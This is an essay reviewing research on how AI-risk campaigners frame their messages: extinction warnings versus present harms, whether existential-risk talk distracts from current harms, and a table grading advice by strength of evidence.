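Since ChatGPT appeared, campaigners have had to decide whether to talk about extinction or about harms that people can already see. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend talking about visible harms. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They say public concern rises when a message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health, and report that a test of messages on 1,063 people supports this.

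The advice is plausible, and the reasons given for it resemble Sandman's barriers. But Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications organisations, which have a stake in finding a message that mobilises people. People also worry about AI for different reasons. In Jain's poll, most voters who ranked AI among their top issues didn't expect it to cause extinction. A campaign about jobs could produce a large, angry public that demands retraining schemes and doesn't care whether anyone can control an advanced system. Someone trying to prevent extinction therefore needs to know whether people who hear about jobs go on to support the relevant safety rules.

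Messages about extinction can change moral judgements, as Schubert and his colleagues found when they described a very good long-term future. Priorities and well-informed people's probability estimates are harder to change. Priorities stayed the same in Coleman's experiments, and months of debate in the forecasting tournament barely moved the estimates.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

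Many critics think the larger problem is that warnings of extinction might succeed. They argue that a parliament that spends time on superintelligence has less for biased hiring software, surveillance and misinformation, which hurt people now. They also argue that the warnings suit AI companies, because a company looks important if it seems to be building something extremely powerful, and rules about future systems needn't restrict what it sells today. The *Nature* editorial that Huw Price criticised in 2023 made this objection.

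*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which most participants considered more pressing whichever headlines they had read.

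The result is more convincing because Emma Hoes has no obvious sympathy with the people it helps. She announced it by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase, but its title claims more than the experiments showed. If the two worries were complements, raising one would raise the other, whereas Hoes and Gilardi found only that raising one did not lower the other.

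Their test also can't settle the argument about institutions. A survey respondent can say she worries about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to pick a subject, and a foundation that gives $10 million to research on rogue AI can't give the same $10 million to research on discrimination. To find out whether long-term risks displace present problems in this way, a researcher would have to follow hearings, grants and newspaper space over several years. The experiments also measured the immediate effect of a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage. Hoes put the conclusion modestly in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

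So there is good evidence against the criticism that the public will stop caring about present harms, but no one has yet tested the criticism that money and legislative time will move away from those harms.

### Advice for campaigners, by strength of evidence

No trial has yet shown that a message about civilisational risk changed a government's policy, so all the grades below depend on how far results from health, taxes and ordinary programmes apply to civilisational risk.

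| Advice | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the remedy works, and how | Moderate | Mostly health messages; fear had almost no effect on social and environmental topics |
| Bring officials a cheap, specific measure with proof of its effect | Moderate | One field trial, imprecise, on a measure with few opponents |
| Show officials the options side by side, with the cost per person helped | Moderate | One experiment on invented programmes |
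| Give a numerical range instead of hiding the uncertainty | Moderate | Narrow ranges from ordinary statistics |
| Propose remedies the audience can accept | Weak | Main test was about climate change and American politics |
| Talk about jobs and mental health instead of extinction | Weak | One test, by organisations with a stake in the answer |
| Never frighten people, because it backfires | Evidence against | Few messages as frightening as extinction |
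| Avoid extinction because it makes people forget present harms | Evidence against | Covers opinion, not budgets or laws |

Much of the advice that campaigners give each other isn't in the table because nobody has tested it against an alternative. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees, for example, disagreed about whether to use alarming words with senior officials. A researcher could test this by sending a few hundred officials either an alarming or a duller version of a briefing and counting the replies. Sandman advises people who want to worry an ambivalent audience to stress how unlikely the disaster is, so that the audience will answer that it would still be awful. This may work, but it could easily reassure people who weren't ambivalent to begin with.

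Segerie's advice that advocates should hold many more conversations with politicians is the most important advice that remains untested. ControlAI's tally of supportive lawmakers has no comparison group, but the organisation could create one. It could offer a briefing to a randomly chosen half of the House of Commons this year, compare those members with the rest, and then offer the rest a briefing next year. If about 30% of members would support a measure anyway, a trial of this size would usually detect a rise to 40%. The outcome should be something harder for a politician to do than signing a statement, such as voting against their own party or asking a minister an unwelcome question.
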